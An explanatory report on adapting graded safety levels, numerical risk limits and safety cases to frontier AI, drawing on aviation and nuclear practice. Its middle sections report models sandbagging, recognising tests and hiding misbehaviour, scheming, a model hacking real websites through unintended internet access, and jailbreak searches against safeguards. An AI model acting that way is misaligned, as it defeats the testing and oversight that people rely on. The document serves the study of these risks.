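Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, for illustration. The estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion per year comes from outside research, but its 90 percent interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $1 billion reference is only 0.2 percent of the central estimate, so nobody could tell from crime statistics if a model exceeded it. An airline industry, by contrast, would soon notice if it exceeded its accident allowance.

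The capability threshold they propose for cyberattacks also doesn't follow from the harm limit. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could at least sometimes complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. But in their calculation, a publicly available model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion of harm, about 50 times the reference. They say the threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed, because completing the whole attack is a clear change in ability. That is a reasonable argument, but it means this example doesn't show how to derive a capability threshold from a risk limit.

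One proposal gives no estimate of harm from automated AI research, because such research has no precedent. It instead sets a threshold of progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. Three months at that rate would put developers 12 months ahead of the trend, as would a year at double the usual rate. Anthropic's current threshold can be met when progress is twice as fast as before. A common minimum based on the least demanding wording can therefore take effect much later than a company's own rule.

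### How analysts estimate AI risk

Probabilistic risk assessment usually combines the failure rates of a system's parts, but a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways that no engineer has listed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

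In the adapted method, assessors start with what the AI can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They also work backward from possible harms. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their assumptions. The bands avoid false precision, but assessors must still choose the right band, often without any record of similar events.

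Another approach is to model a specific scenario and ask experts to estimate the numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state hackers. Most of the lead researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes risk management for AI. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, given that the previous one succeeded.

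Murray and colleagues took their starting values, for attacks without AI, from crime data and case studies. They then asked experts how each value would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each made about 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For each value, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They discussed their reasoning in a workshop and then revised their answers. A computer then drew many random combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution for the total damage.

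According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the full procedure, the ranges represent the experts' uncertainty within the model. They don't cover the possibility that the model itself is wrong, for example because it omits a route that attackers would use.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. A minority of very high values pulled the average total damage above the range that contained the middle half of the simulated results. For example, if eight experts expect AI to double the damage and a ninth expects it to rise a hundredfold, the average is about a thirteenfold increase, though none of them predicted that.

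Some of the experts also seemed poor at judging their own uncertainty. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's would give wider ranges if they recognized that they might be wrong. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between distance from the group's view and width of range, which varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value three times lower than the starting value without AI, apparently having overlooked that starting value.

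For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. On the ransomware scenario, they compared the model's answers with those of the nine people. Its probability estimates differed by less than 6 percent on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and the increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the people did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because five roles played by one model are likely to share its mistakes.

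In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the calculated risk. In the other two, the risk fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data and so left out the most damaging outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, which is hard to do with words like "significant".

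The models also become outdated quickly. Murray and colleagues assumed that the best AI could solve 55 percent of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the figure at about 93 percent and excluded Cybench because it could no longer distinguish between the best AI systems.

There is still no agreed way to estimate AI risk. The EU's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on what counts as state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI and cover systems with narrow uses.

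### A worked example of a tenfold disagreement

Anterola and colleagues' figures for ransomware attacks on large companies show how much one input can matter. The calculation has three parts:

1. **Attempts.** Criminals make 50,000 attempts per year without AI.
2. **AI assistance.** AI leads to 10 percent more attempts, or 5,000. Of these, 60 percent succeed, and each success costs $4 million.
3. **Safeguard failure.** The developer offers the model only to customers it has vetted, which lets through 0.9 percent of the harm that public access would cause.

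Without the safeguard, the added harm would be:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion per year

With it, the added harm is:

$12 billion × 0.009 = $108 million per year

This is well below $1 billion. If another expert thinks that vetting lets through 9 percent of the harm, because criminals can use front companies and stolen accounts, the result is $1.08 billion, which exceeds the reference. The model and the safeguard are the same in both cases, so the release decision depends entirely on whose estimate one accepts. To settle this, auditors would need to measure how often vetting accepts false identities, how often criminals take over accounts and how often they get around the remaining restrictions. The 0.9 percent figure isn't based on any such measurement.

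The probability of success is also uncertain. The 60 percent figure comes from Mythos Preview completing six of ten simulated attacks. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied separate estimates for each step of an attack, they got 8.4 percent. Using that figure with the original safeguard estimate reduces the estimated added harm to $15 million. Together, the disagreements about safeguards and the probability of success produce harm estimates that differ by a factor of about 70.

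The problem gets worse as analysts multiply more uncertain inputs. If three inputs could each be ten times too high or too low, the highest and lowest possible results would differ by a factor of a million. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the result could still easily be off by a factor of about 50 in either direction. The errors may not be independent, because an expert who overestimates AI on one input will probably do so on the others.

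What the model leaves out may matter just as much. The calculation counts only the extra 5,000 attempts. If criminals behind the original 50,000 also used AI, and their success rate rose from 50 to 60 percent, that would add:

50,000 × 0.1 × $4 million = $20 billion per year

That is more than the $12 billion in the original calculation. But Anterola and colleagues assume that defenders get no benefit from AI, which probably overstates the harm.

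Some conclusions can hold despite errors of this size. Even with the lowest baseline for cybercrime, the calculation gives $13.6 billion of added harm from a public release, far above the reference. If AI-assisted defense canceled all the added harm from low-skilled attackers, a public release would still add about $18 billion at the central baseline. The comparison between public and vetted access is therefore more useful than the claim that vetted access meets the limit. Nuclear risk assessments are similarly better at ranking repairs than at predicting accidents.

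### Biological weapons and the lack of a record

Anterola and colleagues could not derive a limit for biological weapons. Cybercrime is common enough that analysts can eventually correct a bad estimate, but successful, sophisticated biological attacks are almost unknown in modern times. Experts can still estimate the probability of each step in an attack, but they have too few past attacks to check those estimates against.

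Test results are also hard to interpret because an attack has several steps that must all succeed, and most tests so far measure knowledge and planning. In an invented example, an attacker has a 50 percent chance of making a workable plan, a 5 percent chance of producing the weapon and a 10 percent chance of using it effectively, so the overall probability is 0.25 percent. An AI that makes planning certain to succeed only doubles this probability, while one that raises the chance of production to 50 percent increases it tenfold.

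Anthropic has come closer to testing the whole process in trials that compare people working with and without its models. Participants' scores for their written procedures were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of a preset warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the scores had no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance. A procedure with twice the score is not necessarily twice as likely to lead to a successful attack.

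### Verbal ratings and unstated tolerances

Anthropic publishes its overall risk ratings in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk that its models' own harmful actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. The company's August 2026 Risk Report raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

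Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the explanation for this change. Anthropic thought its arguments supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. This caution is sensible, but a reader can't tell whether "low" means twice the earlier risk or a hundred times it, or whether either rating would be acceptable. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous might describe a 1 percent chance of extinction as low, even though it would be a million times Russell's annual limit. METR could challenge the reasoning behind an earlier "very low" rating, but it had no stated limit to compare the risk with.

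Anthropic's report is structured much like a numerical model. It divides the risk into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. Mowshowitz accepts this division as a matter of accounting but doubts that anyone can measure the three parts.

Two disclosures support that doubt, at least for safeguards. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A risk model that assumed the filters were working would have been wrong about those conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity, notes that the company retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons because of this gap, though not above "low". Anthropic also discovered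 only in a later review that a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times during a test and had hacked real websites in three incidents.

Other developers have not set numerical limits either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The highest scores for defining how much risk the company would accept were 22 percent for Meta, 16 percent for OpenAI and 13 percent for xAI.

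None of the twelve companies stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. xAI gave only the size of the harm, more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm does the same. Neither company said whether a one in 1,000 chance of causing such harm would be acceptable. The twelve companies' policies also set no measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

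The scores are partly subjective and cover the companies' written policies, not their practices. SaferAI also has a stake in numerical risk management because it develops the methods. The policies have changed since then, and Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. A stated limit can be useful even if nobody can yet prove that a model meets it, though a developer might reasonably object that a number would look more precise than the evidence allows. Stelling and colleagues point out that a stated limit lets outsiders see when a company lowers its standards, which is harder when the standard is a word like "acceptable".

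### Extinction estimates compared with Russell's limit

The largest survey of AI researchers on this subject, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), had 2,778 respondents. One group of respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent that, within 100 years, AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of predicting world events) at 0.38 percent.

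Converting these estimates to a constant yearly risk makes them comparable with Russell's limit:

| Median estimate | Total risk | Average risk per year | Multiple of Russell's limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | 5% in 100 years | 5.1 × 10^-4 | 51,000 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% by 2100 | 3.9 × 10^-4 | 39,000 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 4.9 × 10^-5 | 4,900 |

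Even the lowest estimate is thousands of times higher than Russell's limit, a much larger gap than the tenfold differences common between the results of risk models. But these estimates cover all AI that anyone might build over many decades. They could all be correct even if every model now in use met the limit, because most of the risk might come from much more powerful systems.

The survey answers also depend on the wording. When the researchers asked another group about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median was 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question. A narrower event can't be more probable than the broader event that includes it. Different people answered each version, but such a large difference in the wrong direction suggests that many respondents did not have a precise probability in mind.

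Surveys like these are good evidence that many experts do not think AI development as a whole comes close to the safety Russell wants, but they can't show that a particular model meets his standard. A forecaster who says "5 percent" about many events can check whether about one in 20 of them happens. Checking estimates of one in 100 million the same way would take hundreds of millions of resolved predictions.

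## Arguments over whether graded schemes suit AI

Developers could borrow the graded levels and safety cases of older industries even if nobody can yet check an AI model against a numerical limit. But those methods relied on conditions that engineers could often take for granted: designs changed slowly, equipment had known uses, most hardware faults were random, long service exposed other problems, the industry survived its accidents, and someone independent checked the work. Frontier AI meets few of these conditions fully.

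### Stable designs and known uses

A released model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change in service, from "learning" AI, which does. The FAA plans to approve only learned AI at first, and most frontier models would count as learned.

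A model's abilities can change after release. McDermid and colleagues point out that users can adapt models and that developers update them much faster than traditional safety engineering expects. Users also find better prompts and connect models to new tools. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests leaving a margin for such changes. Its sketch of a safety case allows for a year of improvements in prompts and tools, plus some further training, after which the developer must write a new case. This is sensible, but the developer has to predict how much a year of better prompting will add. Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin because nobody could measure it reliably.

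New models are a bigger problem because developers build them largely to do things the old ones couldn't. If Downer is right that airliners are safe because each new design resembles the last, experience with one AI model helps in assessing the next only to the extent that the two behave similarly.

Frontier models also have no fixed use. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric vehicle motor that a manufacturer might install at each wheel, on the rear axle only, or in various combinations. They found that analyzing all the possible arrangements was harder than analyzing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, adds that several models could cause a catastrophe together even if each is below the danger threshold alone.

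Developers have some control over whether engineers can list a model's likely hazards, because they choose who can use it and for what. If a company offers a model only to vetted hospitals for summarizing patient records, engineers can list the likely hazards much as they would for a medical device, but they can't do so if the company offers the same model to anyone with a free account.

### Adversaries and models that recognize tests

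Engineers can use test results to predict failures only if the inputs in service resemble those in the tests, and attackers look for inputs that don't. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tries 100 random prompts has a 90 percent chance of finding none that work. An attacker who tries 5,000 has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse it or publish it. Anyone who copies that prompt will get past the safeguards almost every time.

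McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety targets may allow at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while jailbreaks in some AI tests succeed tens of percent of the time. They add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the use, since a jailbreak that produces a rude poem does little harm.

Developers can add more safeguards. Six filters that each stop 90 percent of attacks would together let through one in a million, but only if they failed independently. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. They raise the same concern about "deference", a proposed safety argument that relies on a trusted AI's assessment of another AI.

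The older schemes are also weak against adversaries, as the Triton attack and the flaws in certified chips showed. Common Criteria at least grades products by how capable an attacker they must resist, so it is a better model for AI misuse than SILs.

Some AI models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. A valve cannot recognize a test, so engineers can assume that it works the same way in a realistic test as in an emergency. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, expect that highly capable models will be able to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on tests. They note that researchers who found worrying behavior in models have sometimes also found that the models tried to conceal it.

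Suppose a model would do something harmful in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognizes 90 percent of tests as tests and behaves well in those. In 10,000 tests, it would fail about once instead of ten times, so testers would underestimate the failure rate tenfold. If it recognized every test, they would see no failures, no matter how many tests they ran. Since more testing would do little to fix this, testers would need to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behavior in tests.

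### Random faults and traceable code

Probability calculations work best for random hardware faults, and most AI failures, like most failures of ordinary software, are not of that kind. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is India's edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions. It describes how safety engineers shifted their attention from random faults to design faults as they came to rely on software. Graded levels of software work exist largely because software failures are mostly not random hardware faults.

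Engineers can read ordinary code and trace it to a requirement, but Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a neural network's behavior comes from training data and that people can't interpret the individual weights. Every input also exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. The structural coverage rules that distinguish Levels A, B and C of DO-178C would therefore be very easy to satisfy and would reveal almost nothing.

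### Service experience and survivable accidents

Frontier AI can accumulate service experience much faster than reactors can. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations per day. To support a limit of one harmful failure per million conversations with 99 percent confidence, its developer would need 4.6 million conversations without a harmful failure, which would take about 11 hours.

Relying on service experience works only if someone notices every failure, and a person who gets help with a weapon will not report it. Service experience is therefore good evidence about frequent, visible errors, such as bad medical advice that users complain about, but weak evidence about rare, hidden misuse. The developer also has to start collecting it again with the next model.

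Older industries also learned from accidents that society survived. Collman and colleagues point out that people drove mass-produced cars for more than 50 years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many people died because of the delay, but no car crash could threaten civilization. Developers can learn from many AI accidents in the same way, such as a fraud or a corrupted database, but Collman and colleagues worry most about accidents that society would not survive.

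Extinction also complicates the usual definition of risk. Feakins and colleagues observe that its severity seems infinite, so even a negligible probability would make the risk infinite. They suggest that the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable makes this easier to handle, because it excuses an operator from grossly disproportionate costs. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of reducing its probability at all, and no cost is disproportionate. A regulator would have to give extinction a finite value or, like Russell, set a separate limit on its probability.

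### Independent checkers

In traditional safety engineering, developers do much of the analysis themselves, but McDermid and colleagues note that scrutiny generally becomes more independent as the potential harm increases. Frontier AI has outside reviewers, but most can only criticize a release. McDermid and colleagues also doubt that regulators of particular industries, such as Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, have the powers or capacity to assess general-purpose models.

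Governments could change this condition more easily than the others, because they can give a regulator the power to block a model without waiting for a technical advance. The regulator would still need a good way to judge the evidence, and people disagree about whether to use an assurance level, a numerical target or an argument.

### Levels as a way to organize safety work

One argument for levels is that they can be used without knowing how often an AI will fail. A level specifies which safeguards a company must build and by when. If the company defines the level in advance, its staff can prepare the safeguards and outsiders can check whether it built them. DO-178C and its predecessors have worked this way for decades without guaranteeing a failure rate, and ASL-3 led Anthropic to develop better classifiers. Levels also let companies act before settling every argument about risk.

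Graded schemes are weakest at deciding when a level applies. Kasirzadeh, writing about the first version of Anthropic's policy, treats ASLs as a scale for measuring catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe directly. Such a scale has to reflect the real risk and give different assessors the same result. A model's abilities alone may not reflect its risk well. McDermid and colleagues note that a model able to acquire computers and copy itself could use those computers to search for signs of cancer or to produce pictures of cats.

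Different abilities can also lead to the same dangerous outcome. Collman and colleagues argue that any one of three could be enough to develop an engineered pathogen: deep practical knowledge of biology, a general ability to learn new skills, or very good planning and delegation. A test of biology knowledge could miss a model that has only the general ability to learn.

Kasirzadeh also warned that the open-ended ASL scale might suggest that safeguards can always keep up with capabilities. Anthropic's 2026 decision to stop defining higher levels supports that warning.

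These objections mostly concern what triggers a level, not the safeguards it requires. Companies can avoid some of the objections by applying a level whenever they can't rule out that a model needs it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. This works when engineers know which safeguards to apply, but it helps much less at the highest levels, where nobody knows what would be enough.

### Numbers before levels

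Supporters of numerical limits reply that nobody can say whether safeguards are sufficient without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of 10^-7 per year for events that kill at least 1,000 people. A company could use a limit like this to explain why it chose a particular threshold or safeguard.

The best reply is that the company couldn't show that it meets this limit or Russell's. It could also choose favorable inputs for its risk estimate. Collman and colleagues answer that publishing numbers lets others find errors in them. This is a good reason to state limits and estimates, but not to approve a model just because its estimate is below the limit.

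Developers could also count events that are more common than disasters. Google DeepMind's early framework called for a safety case to keep the number of incidents below a set level. McDermid and colleagues found this odd for such severe harms, since any number above zero seems undesirable. They suggest counting as an incident each time a safeguard has to stop something. These events, like near misses at reactors, would provide data before a disaster occurs.

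### Safety cases in place of levels

A list of required techniques works only if experts know which techniques are effective. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) notes that AI methods differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so developers need alternative arguments to show that a system is safe. A safety case lets them make such an argument with whatever evidence suits the system.

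A safety case can also reveal gaps that an assigned level doesn't show. Under a graded policy, a company can report that its model is below every threshold. Buhl and colleagues would also require it to explain why being below those thresholds makes the model safe enough. They write that safety cases spread after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to question design rules that didn't encourage developers to assess safety comprehensively.

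Few advocates of safety cases want to abolish levels. Buhl and colleagues see safety cases and levels as complementary, and Feakins and colleagues regard SILs as one of several methods that can support a safety case. Anthropic came closest to replacing levels in 2026, when it adopted a "strong argument" as the standard for future models.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize existing AI safety cases. Developers and researchers have mostly used them to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests didn't reveal a dangerous ability. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engineering, where a plane is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They want AI safety cases to cover choices such as what data to train on and whether to use a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

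Feakins and colleagues also found problems with the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, without an argument linking the results to the claim. Another paper treats arguments about an organization's safety culture as relevant only to less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, because the most capable systems may have the greatest need of a careful organization.

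This criticism is persuasive, but a safety case that covers the whole of development could still be wrong. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That answers Greenblatt's point in principle, but a company that wants to release a model still has an incentive to collect only evidence that supports release.

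Graded levels could make safety cases easier to compare. Feakins and colleagues consider AI equivalents of SILs a promising research direction and would like industry standards for the individual hazards that schemes such as ASLs group together.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. This reduction of at least tenfold would correspond only to SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, which requires a safety function to cut risk by a factor of 10 to 100. Even that comparison is generous, because the percentages come from tests that a model might recognize as tests.

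### The charge of unjustified confidence

Collman and colleagues argue that developers' policies imply much more confidence than any of these methods can support. They published their essay through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the views are their own. They reviewed five companies' policies, dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none gave a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

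Safety policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat a test result as the model's true ability, but testing can only show that a model is at least that capable. Critics illustrate the problem by inserting the missing qualifications. Where Anthropic wrote that a standard "is appropriate" for its models, they add "we believe". Where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, they write "we assess to pose". A company that misses a dangerous ability will apply the wrong safeguards and may not find out in time.

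They also object that companies list the risks they can foresee instead of estimating the total risk. In their analogy, someone crossing a minefield has to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those they can't yet detect. They think the policies deal best with the first task and largely ignore the last. They want companies to publish how much risk they would accept, along with estimates of the total risk, how reliable their safeguards are, and how often tests miss a dangerous ability.

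Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which developers can cite as evidence that the policies have improved. But the reports express overall risk in words, so part of the criticism still applies.

A stronger reply is that Collman and colleagues overestimate mature industries when they write that such industries assume they have missed something important and allow for it. But Boeing did not state the crucial assumption in its safety assessment of the 787 battery, and the Reactor Safety Study greatly understated its uncertainty. If older industries often fell short of this standard too, failing to meet it doesn't distinguish AI developers from them.

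This reply makes the companies look less unusual but not much safer. Airlines and nuclear operators could correct their mistakes after accidents, but if Collman and colleagues are right about the worst AI accidents, developers won't be able to. They also claim that superintelligent AI built with current knowledge would most likely lead to disaster. That claim is much more disputed, but their criticism of the policies doesn't depend on it.

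### Machine learning in functional safety standards

Standards bodies have already had to decide what to do when a safety system contains machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI in two ways. One is by use, from AI that makes decisions within a safety function (level A1) to AI that is isolated from it and can't affect it (level D). The other is by how well existing methods can assure the technology:

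- **Class I:** Engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- **Class III:** No known set of methods can reduce the risk sufficiently.

The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, but the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III. The report identifies no adequate methods for Class III technology unless it is isolated at level D. It also allows learning during operation only at that level. A frontier language model would probably be in Class III for most safety functions, because nobody has a complete specification of its behavior or a reliable way to verify it.

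The classification does not depend on the SIL. KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, commented on the draft in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. The commentary points out that the usage levels do not account for the risk of the whole system. AI that stops a small conveyor belt and AI that shuts down a chemical reactor could both be at level A1. Engineers can therefore use the report to decide whether they know how to assure an AI system, but they need another method to decide how much assurance it needs.

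The report also considers conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment under AI control. For example, a simple switch could cut power to an AI-controlled robot whenever someone opens the gate to its enclosure. Engineers can assure the switch without understanding the AI. This works well for machinery, but no comparably simple device can detect that a chatbot's answer would help someone make a weapon.

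ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to go further than its predecessor, TR 5469. Its first part is titled "Requirements", whereas TR 5469 only provides information. BSI, the British standards body, says existing functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. The third part of TS 22440, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

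### Machine learning in aviation

Aviation regulators have set clearer limits. EASA uses three AI levels, distinct from DALs, to describe how people and AI share the work. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI teams up with a person, and Level 3 AI is more autonomous. EASA has published guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine learning only if it is trained offline on labeled examples and contains no items at DAL A or B, which leaves DAL C as the highest level. Developers also can't claim a lower level for a machine learning component just because it is a small part of a larger system.

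EASA asks for "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to data and training. Developers have to show that the training data suit the intended conditions, test the model on separate data, and estimate limits on how much worse it might do on new inputs. This provides some of the confidence that engineers would otherwise get from tracing requirements into code. It works best when developers can define the intended conditions, which is hard for a general-purpose model.

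SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation on a draft, describes similar limits. The standard would cover only offline supervised learning, up to DAL C for aircraft. Manufacturers would still have to analyze the hazards, and could not use the standard if the analysis called for a higher level. The committee gave the uncertainty of new technology as its reason. It left out security and human factors, and planned to address reinforcement learning in a later edition.

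The first edition of the standard was due in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target of June 2027 for a separate analysis of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning, which developers of frontier models use heavily.

The FAA began with a less critical function, rated DAL D. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. A pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

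| Guidance | Machine learning covered | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All types, but learning during operation only if isolated from the safety function | Sorted by use and technology, not by SIL |
| EASA's initial guidance | Offline supervised learning | DAL C |
| Draft ARP6983 / ED-324 | Offline supervised learning | DAL C for aircraft |
| FAA trial with Collins Aerospace | One small network that advises pilots | DAL D |

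These limits may change. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and includes unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) reported that EASA was moving toward such requirements.

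The aviation limits are evidence that graded schemes can accommodate machine learning, but mainly by keeping it out of the most dangerous roles. Under DAL C, the worst expected result of a failure is a "major" condition, not the loss of an airplane. The limits show that regulators don't yet have a way to establish that neural networks would fail rarely enough for Level A, not that the networks would fail too often.

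An aircraft manufacturer can limit the harm a neural network could cause by keeping it away from the flight controls. A frontier AI developer can't do this as easily, because users choose what to do with a general-purpose model. The closest equivalent would be to restrict access to the model or keep dangerous abilities out of it. Developers who want to apply aviation's approach should give as much attention to limiting what a model may do as to the safeguards they add at each assurance level.

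### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Researchers could investigate several of these disputes empirically. They could train models to have hidden abilities and measure how often evaluators miss those abilities. If evaluators found the hidden ability in all 30 models tested, the miss rate would probably be below about 10 percent for models of that kind. Models that hide abilities without being trained to do so might be harder to catch. Researchers could also measure how often different safeguards fail on the same attacks, and whether reviewers who read a safety case find more planted errors than reviewers who receive only the test results.

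Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the results. Suppose two people agree on a 5 percent chance that tests missed a dangerous ability. One may want to release the model because it would speed up medical research, while the other may consider the danger too great. They may also disagree about whether future generations count, or whether a company may impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. Kasirzadeh notes that even choosing how many deaths make an event catastrophic raises questions about who has the authority to decide.

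Disagreements about the burden of proof involve both facts and values. How often tests miss dangerous abilities is a factual question, but whether to treat a model as dangerous when the evidence is uncertain depends on whether delaying useful products with overly strict rules seems worse than risking a disaster with lax ones. A company that sets its own assurance level makes this choice for everyone else, even if it presents the decision as a technical one.
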